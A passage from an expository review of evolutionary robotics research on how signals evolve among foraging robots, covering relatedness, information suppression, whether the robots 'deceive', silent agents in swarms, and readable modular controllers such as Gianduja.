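| **Unrelated, individual selection** | lower | – | – | – |

According to Mitri, working lamps raised scores by 7.1 to 16.7 per cent in the first three treatments and lowered them by 4.7 per cent in the fourth. Useful signals evolved among unrelated robots when selection acted on groups, so high relatedness was not essential.

### The valley between the two codes

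In the runs with clones and group selection, no population that signalled poison switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations, even though signalling food works better. Floreano and colleagues explain this with an image that the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each code is a peak of high scores, and a valley of lower scores lies between them.

A group of clones might signal poison and avoid blue light. If a mutation makes its robots light up at the food instead, every robot that finds food drives the others away, because they still avoid blue light. If a mutation changes the response instead, the robots head for the blue light at the poison. Either group will probably score worse than its parents did, so its genome is unlikely to be copied. To reach the better code, signalling food and approaching blue light, without this drop in score, a genome would have to change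 both the sending rule and the response in the same generation.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely this is. The sending rule depends heavily on two weights, which connect the food and poison inputs to the lamp. The response to blue light depends on eight, which connect the four blue inputs to the two tracks. Suppose just four particular bit flips, two for the lamp and two for the tracks, were enough to switch one code to the other. Each bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, so all four would flip together in about one new genome in 100 million. A run with clones creates only about 50,000 new genomes.

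Populations can also switch codes when they lose little fitness in the transition. In the two middle treatments in the table, robots that signalled poison signalled much less often, so they lost less by abandoning the signal. Four of the runs in these treatments changed from signalling poison to signalling food in the last 200 generations. Floreano and colleagues likewise attribute the changes to the inefficiency of the poison signal. Predicting whether a code will last therefore requires knowing how much the robots would lose without it, as well as what it currently means.

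More recent work suggests that runs can also differ in whether the robots use a signal at all. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) simulated pairs of small wheeled robots with identical genomes. The robots could detect food only by driving over it, and each could emit an on-off signal whose direction the other could sense. Three runs in a small arena reached similar scores in different ways. One pair evolved a referential signal, meaning one emitted almost only in a particular situation, here at the food. Another pair signalled all the time, and the third made no use of the signal. The pair with the referential signal coped best when Montes-Gonzalez enlarged the arena. Three runs are too few to show how common each solution is, but they show that a good score is not evidence of communication.

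### Unrelated robots that light up away from food

When unrelated robots competed individually, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, robots still tended to approach blue light, although one would expect them to evolve to avoid it or at least ignore it. If approach and avoidance were equally likely, robots would tend to approach the light in 17 or more of 20 runs only about once in 800 such experiments.

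Floreano and colleagues propose that this happened in stages. The first robots switched their lamps on and off at random, but because they crowded around the food, more blue light came from there, and robots evolved to approach it. A robot could then reduce the competition at the food by lighting up somewhere else.

The runs with forced random light support the first part of this account. The robots in the main experiment also became less attracted to blue light over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following it no longer helped them.

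The evidence for the last stage, deception, is weaker. A deceptive signal benefits its sender by misleading receivers. Floreano and colleagues show that robots lit up away from food, that others approached blue light, and that groups did worse than those with disabled lamps, but not that a robot gained by luring rivals away. Robots would produce the same pattern if they switched their lamps off at the food to avoid attracting a crowd and left them on elsewhere. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could disable a robot's lamp only when the robot is away from the food and see whether its score falls.

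Mitri's thesis favours the second explanation and concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but hid the food's location. It draws on a generation-by-generation study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009). Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, but they differ on the function of the light emitted away from food. Under the first, the light is a lure. Under the second, it is left over after the robots evolved to stop emitting light at the food.

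### How long the lamp stays on

The network's two ground inputs give each robot a brief memory. When a robot reaches the food, its food input rises to 1. After the robot leaves, the input falls to 95 per cent of its previous value every 50 milliseconds. The poison input works the same way.

An example with invented weights shows how this affects the meaning of the light. Suppose that the connection from the food input to the lamp has a weight of 0.8, and that all the other inputs together contribute −0.2. Then, n steps after the robot has left the food,

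lamp output = tanh(0.8 × 0.95ⁿ − 0.2)

The function tanh preserves sign, so the lamp stays on as long as the sum in brackets is positive. This requires 0.95ⁿ > 0.25, so n must be less than ln 0.25 / ln 0.95, or about 27.03.

| Steps since leaving food | Seconds | Food input | Sum in brackets | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | on |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.279 | on |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.358 | 0.087 | on |
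| 27 | 1.35 | 0.250 | 0.0003 | on |
| 28 | 1.4 | 0.238 | −0.010 | off |

The lamp goes out at step 28, about 1.4 seconds after the robot leaves the food. The light therefore means that the robot is at the food or has just left it. An observer who took it to mean only that the robot is at the food would count every signal from a robot that had just left as a false alarm.

The delay also depends on the other inputs. If they contribute −0.5, the lamp goes out after half a second. If they contribute −0.05, it goes out after 2.75 seconds, and if their contribution is positive, it stays on. Most of these inputs come from the camera, so the same robot may keep its lamp on longer in one part of the arena than in another.

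This memory is probably more important for robots that signal poison. A robot needs to leave the poison quickly to stop losing points, but its lamp can stay on for a while as it drives away.

Anyone repeating this calculation with a real genome would first have to resolve a discrepancy between the sources. The 2007 paper describes ten inputs and 30 weights. Mitri's thesis describes the same experiment with 11 inputs and 33 weights, and with a 20 per cent chance of recombination instead of 5 per cent. The extra input is always −1, which allows a robot to act even when it senses nothing. In the example, a weight of 0.2 on this input would supply the −0.2 on its own, and the lamp would go out after 1.4 seconds wherever the robot was.

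### What the weights show about one robot

Ten of the 30 weights determine when the lamp is on, and the other 20 control the tracks. Because the network has no hidden neurons, an observer who knows the weights and the current inputs can calculate exactly what the robot will do next.

The weights also show how a robot responds to light. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the blue input for the robot's left side has a weight of −0.4 to the left track and +0.6 to the right track. Blue light on the left then pushes the left track backwards and the right track forwards, so the robot turns left, towards the light. If the signs were reversed, it would turn away. To find out whether the robot reaches the light, the observer must also check the weights for the other three directions, because the light moves across the camera's view as the robot turns.

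In a group of clones, one set of 30 weights describes all ten robots. A group of unrelated robots has ten different sets, or 300 weights in total, and the average of those sets may not describe any robot in the group.

### What the weights leave out about the group

Even in a group of clones, the number of lamps lit at the food depends on how many robots are there and where they stand, as well as on the weights, because one robot's light is another robot's input. Suppose that the food input has a weight of 0.8 to the lamp, as before, and each of the four blue inputs has a weight of −0.5. If the blue inputs add up to 0.4, the lamp's sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a robot at the food lights up. If more lit robots arrive and their total rises to 1.8, the sum becomes 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the lamp goes out while the robot is still at the food. Its neighbours then see less blue light, and some of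 their lamps may come back on.

The weights also don't show where robots spend their time. Suppose that robots always have their lamps on at both the food and the poison, so their s is 0, but they spend 40 per cent of their time at the food and only 1 per cent at the poison, because they have evolved to leave it at once. A lit robot on either paper circle is then at the food about 98 per cent of the time. The light is a good guide to food because of how the robots move, even though an s of 0 suggests that it does not distinguish food from poison.

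In a later version of the experiment, described in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller found that runs with more light scored better when the robots were clones but worse when they were unrelated. Recording how often the lamps were on was therefore not enough, so they measured reliability by checking whether the blue light that reached a robot's camera came from the direction of the food.

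### Two objects, one colour and a simulator

The arena held only two red objects, one food and one poison. Blue light at the poison could therefore mean "poison here" or "go to the other red light", and a robot would end up at the food under either meaning. Distinguishing the two meanings would require a third object.

The robots also had only one colour of light, and a robot with its lamp off was invisible to the others unless it blocked some of the red light. Unlike in Lewis's game, a dark lamp could not work as a second signal, because a receiver could not tell a dark robot from an empty patch of floor.

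Mitri suggests several variations, including one with more than one patch of food. The brightest patch might then be full, and robots might do better to head for a moderately bright one. The same light could mean "come here" when dim and "no room" when bright, and the numbers s and b could not represent that difference.

Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* that communication rules evolved in this way also stay the same once the robots are in use. The robots therefore cannot adapt the rules to a new environment, but an observer who has worked them out does not have to check whether they have since changed.

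The robots evolved entirely in a simulator. Floreano and colleagues then loaded evolved genomes into physical robots and report that these behaved in the same way. This test matters because robots often fail in the real world if their simulator left out something important, as Floreano and Keller (2010) warn in their review *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. The test shows that the evolved rules can work with real cameras, lamps and tracks, but the scores, the split between 12 food runs and eight poison runs, and the changes from one code to the other all come from the simulator.

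## How competition and chance change what a signal says (2009 to 2016)

In the 2007 experiment, unrelated robots that competed individually still tended to approach blue light, although they lit up mainly away from the food. To find out why, Mitri and colleagues repeated this treatment in 2009 and followed 20 populations for 500 generations.

### How a crowd gives the food away

The researchers first traced how quickly randomly lit lamps became a cue to the food. From generation 3, blue light was brighter near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots approached blue light significantly more often than they retreated from it.

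A rough calculation shows why this happened so early. The food circle covers about 2.4 per cent of the arena. If robots spend a tenth of their time there and are otherwise spread evenly over the rest of the arena, they emit about 4.5 times as much blue light per square metre inside the circle as outside it.

In the main runs, the evolved networks controlled the lamps. Robots in the first generations lit up about half the time, wherever they were, so the light again began as a cue. But a robot that lit up at the food now risked attracting rivals, so selection favoured robots that kept their lamps off there.

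### An index of information

To follow this process, Mitri and colleagues measured what reached the robots' cameras. At each time step before a robot found the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from the brightest blue to the dimmest. They then calculated how often the food lay in the brightest quarter (p₁), the second brightest (p₂), and so on. The information index I compares the uncertainty in these four proportions with the greatest possible uncertainty:

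H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

If the light gives no hint of the food's direction, all four proportions are 0.25, H equals ln 4 (about 1.39), and I is 0. If the food always lies in the quarter with the same rank, H is 0 and I is 1. Some invented proportions show what the values in between can mean:

| Food in brightest, second, third and dimmest quarter | H | I |
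|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 52%, 16%, 16%, 16% | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 16%, 16%, 16%, 52% | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same I, although the brightest light points towards the food in one and usually away from it in the other. The index therefore measures how much a robot could learn from the light, but not which way it should turn. To work that out, an observer also needs to know how the robots respond to blue light, which Mitri and colleagues measured in much the same way as in 2007.

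The value of I rose quickly and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It then fell until about generation 46, as robots lit up less, especially at the food. After generation 52, they were much less likely to light up at the food than at the poison.

The receivers changed later than the senders. Attraction to blue light kept growing until generation 36, although the light had been growing less informative for 20 generations. The attraction then declined until about generation 200. An observer who judged the light by how strongly it attracted robots would have overrated it most just after it had lost much of its value.

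### Why the information never reached zero

Selection seemed to favour complete concealment, yet I settled above zero after 50 to 100 generations, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light to the end. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the changing cost of lighting up at the food. Roughly,

expected loss = (number of extra robots attracted) × (points lost per extra robot)

Suppose a lamp lit at the food attracts two extra robots, and each lowers the sender's score by 10 points. The sender then loses 20 points by lighting up, so selection acts against it. As the light becomes less informative, robots gain less by following it and evolve to respond less. If the lamp attracts only half an extra robot on average, the sender loses 5 points, and selection against lighting up is much weaker. Meanwhile, mutation keeps producing robots that light up at the food. If they become common,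 the light becomes informative again, more robots follow it, and senders lose more points. The population settles where mutation and this weakened selection balance.

If this explanation is right, selection against lighting up at the food should be stronger in generations when robots are more attracted to blue light. Mitri estimated the strength of selection in each generation from the rank correlation between how often robots lit up at the food and how well they scored. The correlation between attraction and selection against lighting up had the expected sign, but it averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Attraction therefore explains only a small part of the variation in selection from one generation to the next.

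In another test, the researchers made mutation and recombination 100 times rarer from generation 250 onwards. Robots then lit up at the food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, which is consistent with mutation having caused much of the lighting. Neither I nor the robots' attraction changed significantly, however. Each robot gave off less light at the food, but more robots were there, because with fewer harmful mutations they foraged better and crowded more closely around it. Lamp use alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how informative the light was.

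### A population without a single code

By the last ten generations, the robots differed widely. Of the 200,000 robots in the 20 populations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. Blue light repelled 32.6 per cent of them, and 36.1 per cent were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

These percentages count any score below zero as repulsion, so some of the repelled robots may have been nearly indifferent. They also combine all 20 populations, so some of the variation could lie between populations rather than within them, but Mitri and colleagues measured the spread within each population. On the scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of the response averaged 0.15, compared with a mean response of 0.05. The standard deviation was also larger than in the runs with forced random light, where following the light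 was more useful and selection on the response was therefore stronger.

No single interpretation of blue light fits every robot in such a population. In a typical group of ten, about six robots would never light up at the food, one would do so most of the time, and three would move away from blue light. It would therefore be wrong to say that blue light means food for most senders, or that it attracts a third of the receivers. On average, robots are slightly attracted to blue light, but few of them individually respond that way. An observer would have to interpret each robot separately and start again in the next generation, when mutation and recombination had produced new genomes.

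A few robots also supply much of the signal. If all robots spend equally long at the food, the 11.2 per cent that light up there more than half the time must produce at least two-fifths of the light emitted there. Removing them would change the signal far more than removing the same number at random.

The variation may also help explain why groups did worse with working lamps than with disabled ones. Mitri found that 97.7 per cent of robots had moderate responses to blue light and scored about equally well. The other 2.3 per cent had extreme responses and averaged only 0.01, compared with a best average of 0.29 for any level of response. Mitri attributes the groups' lower scores to these robots. But if they had averaged 0.29, the overall average would have risen by only about 2 per cent, less than half of the 4.7 per cent loss in the 2007 treatment, so robots with moderate responses must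 also have done worse with working lamps.

### How relatedness restores reliability

Hiding the food pays less when the robots that would find it are related to the sender. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, state the condition that the biologist William Hamilton derived for behaviour that helps others at a cost to the helper. Such behaviour spreads when

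rb − c > 0

where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper. For example, if lighting up at the food costs a robot 10 points and brings the others 16, it should spread when r exceeds 0.625.

In their 2011 experiment, Mitri and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. Each group had eight robots, only six of which could fit around the food, and selection acted on individuals. The researchers defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal was a clone of the sender, and varied it by mixing clones in different proportions. In a group with six clones and two other robots, the sender has a 6/8 chance of being one of the six, and five of the seven possible receivers are then its clones, so relatedness is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54.

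They measured reliability with an index R, which uses the same formula as I but omits time steps when a robot sees no blue light. In an earlier set of runs with clones, Mitri obtained an I of 0.16 and an R of 0.36 for the same robots. R was higher because the robots often saw no blue light, but when they did, it was a fairly good guide to the food.

R rose with relatedness, with a correlation of 0.58. Robots in more closely related groups lit up more often at the food and less often at the poison or elsewhere. Their scores also rose with relatedness, up to 0.75. The total amount of light, by contrast, did not vary significantly with relatedness and was a poor guide to how well a population did:

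| Relatedness | Clones in a group of eight | Correlation of score with amount of light | Correlation of score with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | none | −0.49 | not significant |
| **0.25** | 3, 3 and 2 | not significant | above 0.6 |
| **0.54** | 6, and 2 unrelated robots | not significant | above 0.6 |
| **0.75** | 7, and 1 unrelated robot | not significant | above 0.6 |
| **1** | 8 | 0.88 | above 0.6 |

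Biologists often use signalling frequency as a proxy for honesty because they cannot read an animal's sensory input. The table suggests that this can mislead when signalling carries little penalty. In further runs, Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points from a robot for each time step its lamp was on. The amount of light then predicted the score better in closely related groups, but more light still went with lower scores at relatedness 0 and 0.25.

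To check that signalling caused the differences in score, the researchers also evolved robots that could not see blue light. Among these robots, scores did not vary significantly with relatedness. At relatedness 0, the blind robots scored better than the sighted ones, and their light was more reliable. No robot could exploit this light, so selection did not favour suppressing it, and only the experimenters could read it. A high R therefore shows that light could guide a robot to food, but the robots may not be using it.

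Relatedness has a similar effect on bacteria that coordinate by releasing signal molecules. In a selection experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown*, populations with lower relatedness evolved lower activity in a gene involved in making the signal.

### Twenty populations and two codes

Signals can differ even without conflict. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* (2012), Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 populations of cooperative robots under identical conditions. Each group had 20 clones in an arena with one food patch and no poison. The food did not glow, so a robot could sense it only when on top of it. Robots could emit blue or green light, but not both at once. Their score was the share of 1,200 time steps they spent on the food.

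After 1,000 generations, robots in every population used one colour to mark food. Wischmann and colleagues call this the primary colour, whether blue or green, and the other the secondary colour. Robots emitted the primary colour about 86 per cent of the time on food and 6 per cent of the time elsewhere. Robots in 11 populations hardly used the secondary colour, while those in the other nine often emitted it away from food, so that it marked the food's absence. The 11 one-signal populations scored 0.196 on average, and the nine two-signal populations scored 0.168.

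The researchers looked for the origin of this difference by blocking signals. They prevented robots from emitting one colour in one place, either on the food or away from it, and measured the score again. They did this at each of the 1,000 generations in all 20 populations:

| Blocked light | One-signal populations | Two-signal populations |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary colour on food** | Score falls from generation 20 onwards | Score falls |
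| **Secondary colour away from food** | No significant effect in any generation | Score falls in every generation after the first |
| **Primary colour away from food** | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| **Secondary colour on food** | No significant effect | No significant effect |

In the early generations, researchers could not distinguish a useful signal from a by-product of untuned networks using recordings alone; they had to block the light. For the first few dozen generations, robots in the one-signal populations also emitted the secondary colour away from food. The colour correlated with the absence of food, as it did in the two-signal populations, but blocking it made no difference to the score. In the two-signal populations, a light in the same place already helped the group.

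### How early chance events become fixed

Wischmann and colleagues attribute the two codes to historical contingency, meaning that the outcome depends on which chance events happen first. Biologists usually explain differences between signalling systems by differences in habitat or by mate choice, but the experiment had neither.

The populations diverged within ten generations. In the one-signal populations, the primary colour on food soon became more common than the secondary colour elsewhere, which had almost disappeared by generation 50. In the two-signal populations, the secondary colour spread faster. It already improved the score, so selection acted against mutations that removed it, and later changes built on a system that included it.

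The blocking test also shows that a valley of lower scores separates the two codes, as in the 2007 experiment. Blocking the secondary colour lowers the score, and a mutation that stopped robots emitting that colour without changing their responses would have the same immediate effect.

It is less certain that the order of mutations decided the outcome. Each population started from its own 100 random genomes, and in the two-signal populations the secondary colour was already useful by generation 2, so some of the difference may have been present in the starting genomes. Wischmann and colleagues could have separated these causes by restarting evolution many times from the same early generation with different random mutations. If every restart had ended in the same code, the outcome would already have been determined by that generation.

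### A worse code that wins against strangers

Wischmann and colleagues then placed ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another. They tested every pairing of the 20 populations, using many groups from each. At most 14 robots could fit on the food.

All populations scored lower when competing with strangers than on their own, but scores fell by 43.6 per cent in the one-signal populations and by 16.1 per cent in the two-signal populations. The two-signal populations, which had scored lower on their own, now scored higher, at 0.14 against 0.111. No population had evolved to compete with strangers, so the two-signal code was robust as a side effect of its evolutionary history.

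The scores are averages over all opponents, including populations with the same type of code, so they do not show the result of a typical contest between the two types. They also do not show what caused the reversal. The colours may have contributed, because if one population marks food with green and another marks its absence with green, each group's signals can mislead the other. Sorting the contests by colour would show how much this mattered. How well a code works depends on who else can see it, so a population's score when tested alone does not predict which code would survive in competition.

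### Silent agents in a signalling population

Witkowski and Ikegami (2016), in *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, studied a different conflict, in which agents can benefit from signals without spending energy to produce them. They simulated about 200 agents searching a three-dimensional space for food that none of them could sense. Each agent could detect only signals from others within a certain range. Its network set its movements and the strength of its own signal, from 0 to 1. Agents that gathered enough energy produced mutated copies of themselves, and those that ran out died.

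The agents evolved to gather in swarms. In nearly all swarming agents, strong incoming signals caused fast turning, which kept an agent near its neighbours. A swarm that found food could therefore stay there, while single agents drifted away. When the researchers switched off all signalling, the swarms broke up at once. The signal indicated little more than an agent's presence, but it was useful because it helped agents stay near food, where they survived and multiplied.

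Signalling also used energy. Witkowski and Ikegami silenced five randomly chosen agents by changing only the network weights that controlled their signals, so the agents still moved as before. After about 200,000 time steps, their descendants had replaced the whole population, and the swarming had stopped. By chance alone, the descendants of five agents among 200 would take over about once in 40 attempts, so silence was probably an advantage.

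That advantage was small, because agents normally signalled at a strength of between 0.2 and 0.5, which used only 2 to 5 per cent as much energy as moving. A silent agent saved this energy and could still follow the others, but the benefit disappeared as signallers became rare. After the takeover, silence no longer meant that a region was probably empty, because the region could be full of silent agents.

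When Witkowski and Ikegami let the simulation continue, signalling eventually evolved again. They consider a takeover by silent agents unlikely without their intervention, because mutations changed each weight only slightly. Signals therefore weakened gradually, and groups that signalled too little to hold together lost out to other groups. The experiment shows that silent agents can invade a signalling population, but not that such a population will normally produce them.

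### Whether robots can deceive

Many people would call some of this behaviour deception. In *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, Yong (2009) reported that the robots in the 2009 experiment had come to "conceal that information and deceive one another". Mitri and colleagues themselves used the term "information suppression".

Biologists often define deception by its function, without any claim about what the signaller thinks. Mitri defines a deceptive signal as one that evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that do not receive it. Great tits, for example, give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from crowded food.

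In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) also defines cheating by behaviour. Two animals compete for a resource, and each knows only its own strength. An honest animal gives signal A if it is strong and signal B if it is weak, while a cheat is a weak animal that gives signal A. In the simulations, honest animals and cheats could coexist because the success of each type depended on how common the others were. Populations that started with eight selected strategies often evolved signalling, whereas those that started with a random mixture of all 36 usually did not.

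The objection to the functional definition is that deceiving someone ordinarily means making them believe something false, usually on purpose. A robot controlled by 33 weights has no beliefs and no purpose in lighting its lamp. The word "deceive" may also lead an observer to expect the flexibility of a human liar, who can invent a new lie when an old one fails, whereas the robot keeps applying the same weights.

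The functional definition of deception can be defended as testable and as describing a real phenomenon, in which a sender benefits because receivers respond in a way that harms them. This is a good reason to keep "deception" as a technical term, provided that the writer defines it. Readers who see the word in a headline without the definition are likely to take it in its ordinary sense.

Even under the functional definition, "deceive" describes the 2009 result poorly. Mitri and colleagues report that the robots produced less light overall, with the steepest drop at the food. This pattern fits hiding the food better than luring rivals elsewhere.

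A robot also gained little from the harm itself. It competed with 999 others to become a parent, but only nine of them shared its arena, so lowering their scores would hardly have improved its rank. It mainly gained a better chance of keeping its own place at the food. Witkowski and Ikegami's silent agents likewise harmed the group by withholding a signal rather than sending a misleading one.

A signal also can't be false unless it has an established meaning. In Számadó's game, signal A is false when a weak animal gives it, because A normally comes from strong animals. The blue light in the 2009 populations had no such meaning by the end, because most robots never lit up at the food and a third of them moved away from the light.

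## Swarms whose communication rules can be read (2016 to 2026)

Most researchers who evolve signals let the robots' neural networks take whatever form works and interpret the result afterwards. Quinn, for example, could understand one network's wiring only after reducing it to four neurons. Others restrict the robots in advance so that a person can directly read the rules for sending signals and responding to them. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) reviews one such approach, automatic modular design, in which an algorithm assembles controllers from ready-made modules. Readable rules make much of the later analysis unnecessary, but someone who has read them may still not know what the signals mean.

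### A controller made of modules

*Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots endowed with local communication* (Hasselmann and Birattari, 2020) describes Gianduja, a method that applies modular design to signalling. Gianduja produces controllers for e-pucks, round two-wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across. Every 100 milliseconds, each robot broadcasts an infrared ping with a range of about 70 centimetres, and robots that receive it can estimate where the sender is. One bit of the ping, either on or off, serves as the message and has no meaning at the start.

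Each controller is a probabilistic finite-state machine. Each state sets the robot's behaviour, and the robot may move to another state when a condition holds. A machine has at most four states, with at most four transitions out of each. Gianduja selects from eight behaviours: wandering, standing still, and driving towards or away from a light, from neighbours, or from neighbours that are sending the message. The conditions are based on floor colour, the number of neighbours, the number of neighbours sending the message, or chance alone.

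An optimiser chooses the states, transitions and settings, including the states in which the robot sends the message. It generates candidate machines at random, tests them in simulation and discards those that do significantly worse than others. It then generates new candidates similar to the survivors and repeats the process until it has run 200,000 simulations.

Hasselmann and Birattari define the meaning of a message as the conditions under which a robot sends it and its effects on the behaviour of robots that receive it. The definition covers both halves of a convention, sending and responding, but not why the optimiser kept them.

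Even a single condition takes some care to read. A robot that responds to messages changes state with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(η(ξ − b)))

where b is the number of neighbours sending the message, ξ is the number at which the probability reaches one half, and η sets how steeply it rises. Suppose that ξ is 2 and η is 3. It is tempting to read the condition as "respond when at least two neighbours are sending". With one sender, p is only about 0.05. But if the robot checks the condition in every 100-millisecond control cycle, it has a 91 per cent chance of responding to that one sender within five seconds. With no sender at all, it would still change state after about 40 seconds on average.

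### One machine, state by state

In a mission called Decision, 20 robots start at random positions in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres. A spot in the centre is black in some trials and white in others, and a light shines from beyond the right-hand wall. The robots should gather in the right half if the spot is white and in the left half if it is black. They have 120 seconds. The score starts at 24,000 and drops by one for every robot in the wrong half in each control cycle.

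Hasselmann and Birattari describe a two-state machine that Gianduja produced for this mission:

| State | Movement | Message | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Away from the light | Off | To the second state, on white floor or on receiving the message |
| **Second** | Towards the light | On | None described |

If the spot is black, nothing triggers a change and the robots drive left, which is the correct side. If it is white, the first robot to cross it turns round and begins to send a message. Robots that receive the message also turn round and send it on, so a robot can go to the correct side without visiting the spot.

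Hasselmann and Birattari translate the message as "I stepped on the white spot" for the sender and "Go towards the light" for the receiver. The first translation is wrong for some senders, because a robot that turned round in response to a message sends the same message without having been on the spot. "I am heading for the light" fits every sender, because a robot sends the message whenever it is in the second state. Anyone who can read the state machine can make this correction quickly, whereas an observer with only recordings would have to work out which robots had touched the spot.

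If the machine really has no transition back, a robot that mistakes a black spot for a white one will send its neighbours the wrong way, and they will pass the error on.

Other runs of the optimiser produced the opposite default, in which the robots drive towards the light at first and the message indicates a black spot. Readable controllers therefore develop different conventions from run to run, as the neural networks of 2007 did.

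### Comparison with a neural network and with silent robots

To find out whether communication helped, Hasselmann and Birattari compared Gianduja with Chocolate, an earlier method that uses the same kind of machine without messages. They also compared it with EvoCom, which evolves a neural network with the same sensors and the same one-bit message. EvoCom's network has 30 inputs, three outputs and no hidden neurons.

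Each method produced 14 controllers for each of three missions, and the researchers tested all of them in simulation and on 20 physical e-pucks. In Aggregation, the robots had to gather on a white spot and ignore a black one. In Stop, they had to find a small white spot and then all stand still.

| Mission | Simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggregation** | Gianduja significantly better than both others | Gianduja and Chocolate similar, both significantly better than EvoCom |
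| **Stop** | Gianduja significantly better than both | Gianduja significantly better than both |
| **Decision** | Gianduja significantly better than both | Gianduja significantly better than both |

In Aggregation, Gianduja's robots sent the message from the white spot and others drove towards them, while Chocolate's robots wandered until they found the spot. Hasselmann and Birattari suggest that Gianduja's advantage disappeared on physical robots because they can only roughly estimate a sender's direction.

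EvoCom did worse overall than Chocolate, which cannot communicate. This doesn't show that neural networks are poor at developing signals, since Hasselmann and Birattari wanted a general-purpose network for comparison and did not look for the best one. Gianduja also had the advantage of starting with a complete response to a signal, "drive towards neighbours that are sending the message", so the optimiser only had to find a use for it. Blythe and Scott-Phillips likewise saw communication emerge only when they supplied one half of it. Hasselmann and Birattari make a similar point in the method's favour, arguing that a smaller space of designs makes it easier for sending and responding to arise together.

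### Conditions that make no difference

A second set of missions ran only in simulation. The robots could send two or three bits, and a stationary e-puck served as a beacon. In Beacon Stop, the beacon began to send message 1 or message 2 after 40 to 60 seconds, and the robots had to stop when it did. In one machine for this mission, a robot stops if it receives message 1 while on grey floor, or message 2 with few neighbours around. It then sends message 2.

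In this mission, both messages mean "stop", but a reader has to know the arena as well as the machine to see this. Message 1 literally means "stop if the floor is grey", and the whole floor is grey, so the condition is always true. The limit on neighbours hardly matters either, because the machine's settings make it easy to satisfy.

EvoCom's robots also did reasonably well in Beacon Stop, but they drove about until the walls stopped them. This took about as long as the beacon took to start, so an observer could have thought they were obeying it. In supplementary tests, Hasselmann and Birattari enlarged the arena and the swarm by factors of up to 16. Gianduja's robots still performed well, while the scores of EvoCom's robots fell sharply in the simulator used to produce them. Because the distance to the walls had changed, these tests could distinguish robots that obeyed the beacon from robots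 stopped by the walls, which the original trials could not.

In Beacon Aggregation, message 1 should have sent robots to a black spot and message 2 to a white one. Instead, the robots stopped on whichever spot they found and divided about evenly between the two. Hasselmann and Birattari call the meaning of the messages in this mission unclear. In the example machine, robots stop on either spot no matter what the beacon sends, which suggests that the messages had no meaning. Even so, the two-bit version of EvoCom had a median score 84 per cent below that of two-bit Gianduja, so here, as in Montes-Gonzalez's experiment, a comparatively good score was not evidence of communication.

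### What the restriction costs

Hasselmann and Birattari suspected that four states were too few for Beacon Aggregation. In the supplementary tests, they allowed six states with six transitions each, which raised the maximum number of transitions from 16 to 36, and they doubled the length of a trial. The robots then gathered on the correct spot in most cases. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much the extra states contributed.

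Machines can become hard to read well before that. In Beacon Decision, message 1 should send robots to the black quarter of the floor, which is next to the light, and message 2 should send them to the grey part. Hasselmann and Birattari describe one machine for this mission as "hardly readable" because its few states have so many transitions. They still translate message 1 as "Go away from the light" and message 2 as "Go towards the light", which is the reverse of what the mission requires. The translation may be a slip, or it may describe the first state each message triggers rather than where the robots end up, since after message 1 they cycle between several states. In either case, the rule's apparent meaning differs from its effect, even though the machine has at most four states.

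The modules also limit what a message can be and how robots can respond to it. A Gianduja robot's message stays the same as long as the robot remains in one state, so nothing like the fluctuating signal of Marocco and Nolfi's robots could evolve within a state. A robot that receives a message can only approach, retreat or change state. Part of the code's simplicity therefore comes from the designers. Robots can also respond to the number of neighbours, so a standing robot can influence others without sending any message.

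Modular controllers usually lose less performance than neural networks when they move from a simulator to physical robots. But according to Hasselmann, an expert in swarm robotics has to write the modules. *AutoMoDe-Arlequin* (2020) reduces this work by evolving a set of small neural networks once, then assembling them into state machines for different missions. This makes the controllers harder to interpret, because an observer can read when a robot switches between networks but needs further analysis to understand what each network does.

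*Automatic Modular Design of Behavior Trees with Communication Capabilities* (Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari, 2019) also uses a readable structure, the behaviour tree, which arranges actions and conditions in branches. It presents a human designer's solutions next to the optimiser's, so readers can compare them and get an idea of what a sensible use of messages in the mission would look like.

The dissertation *Automatic design of pheromone-based stigmergy in robot swarms* extends automatic modular design to robots that communicate by altering their surroundings, as ants do when they lay trails. This makes the signals harder to interpret because a mark can outlast the situation in which a robot made it. An observer who knew the rule for leaving marks could infer what was true when the robot passed, but would also need to know how long marks last.

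### A signal written as an equation

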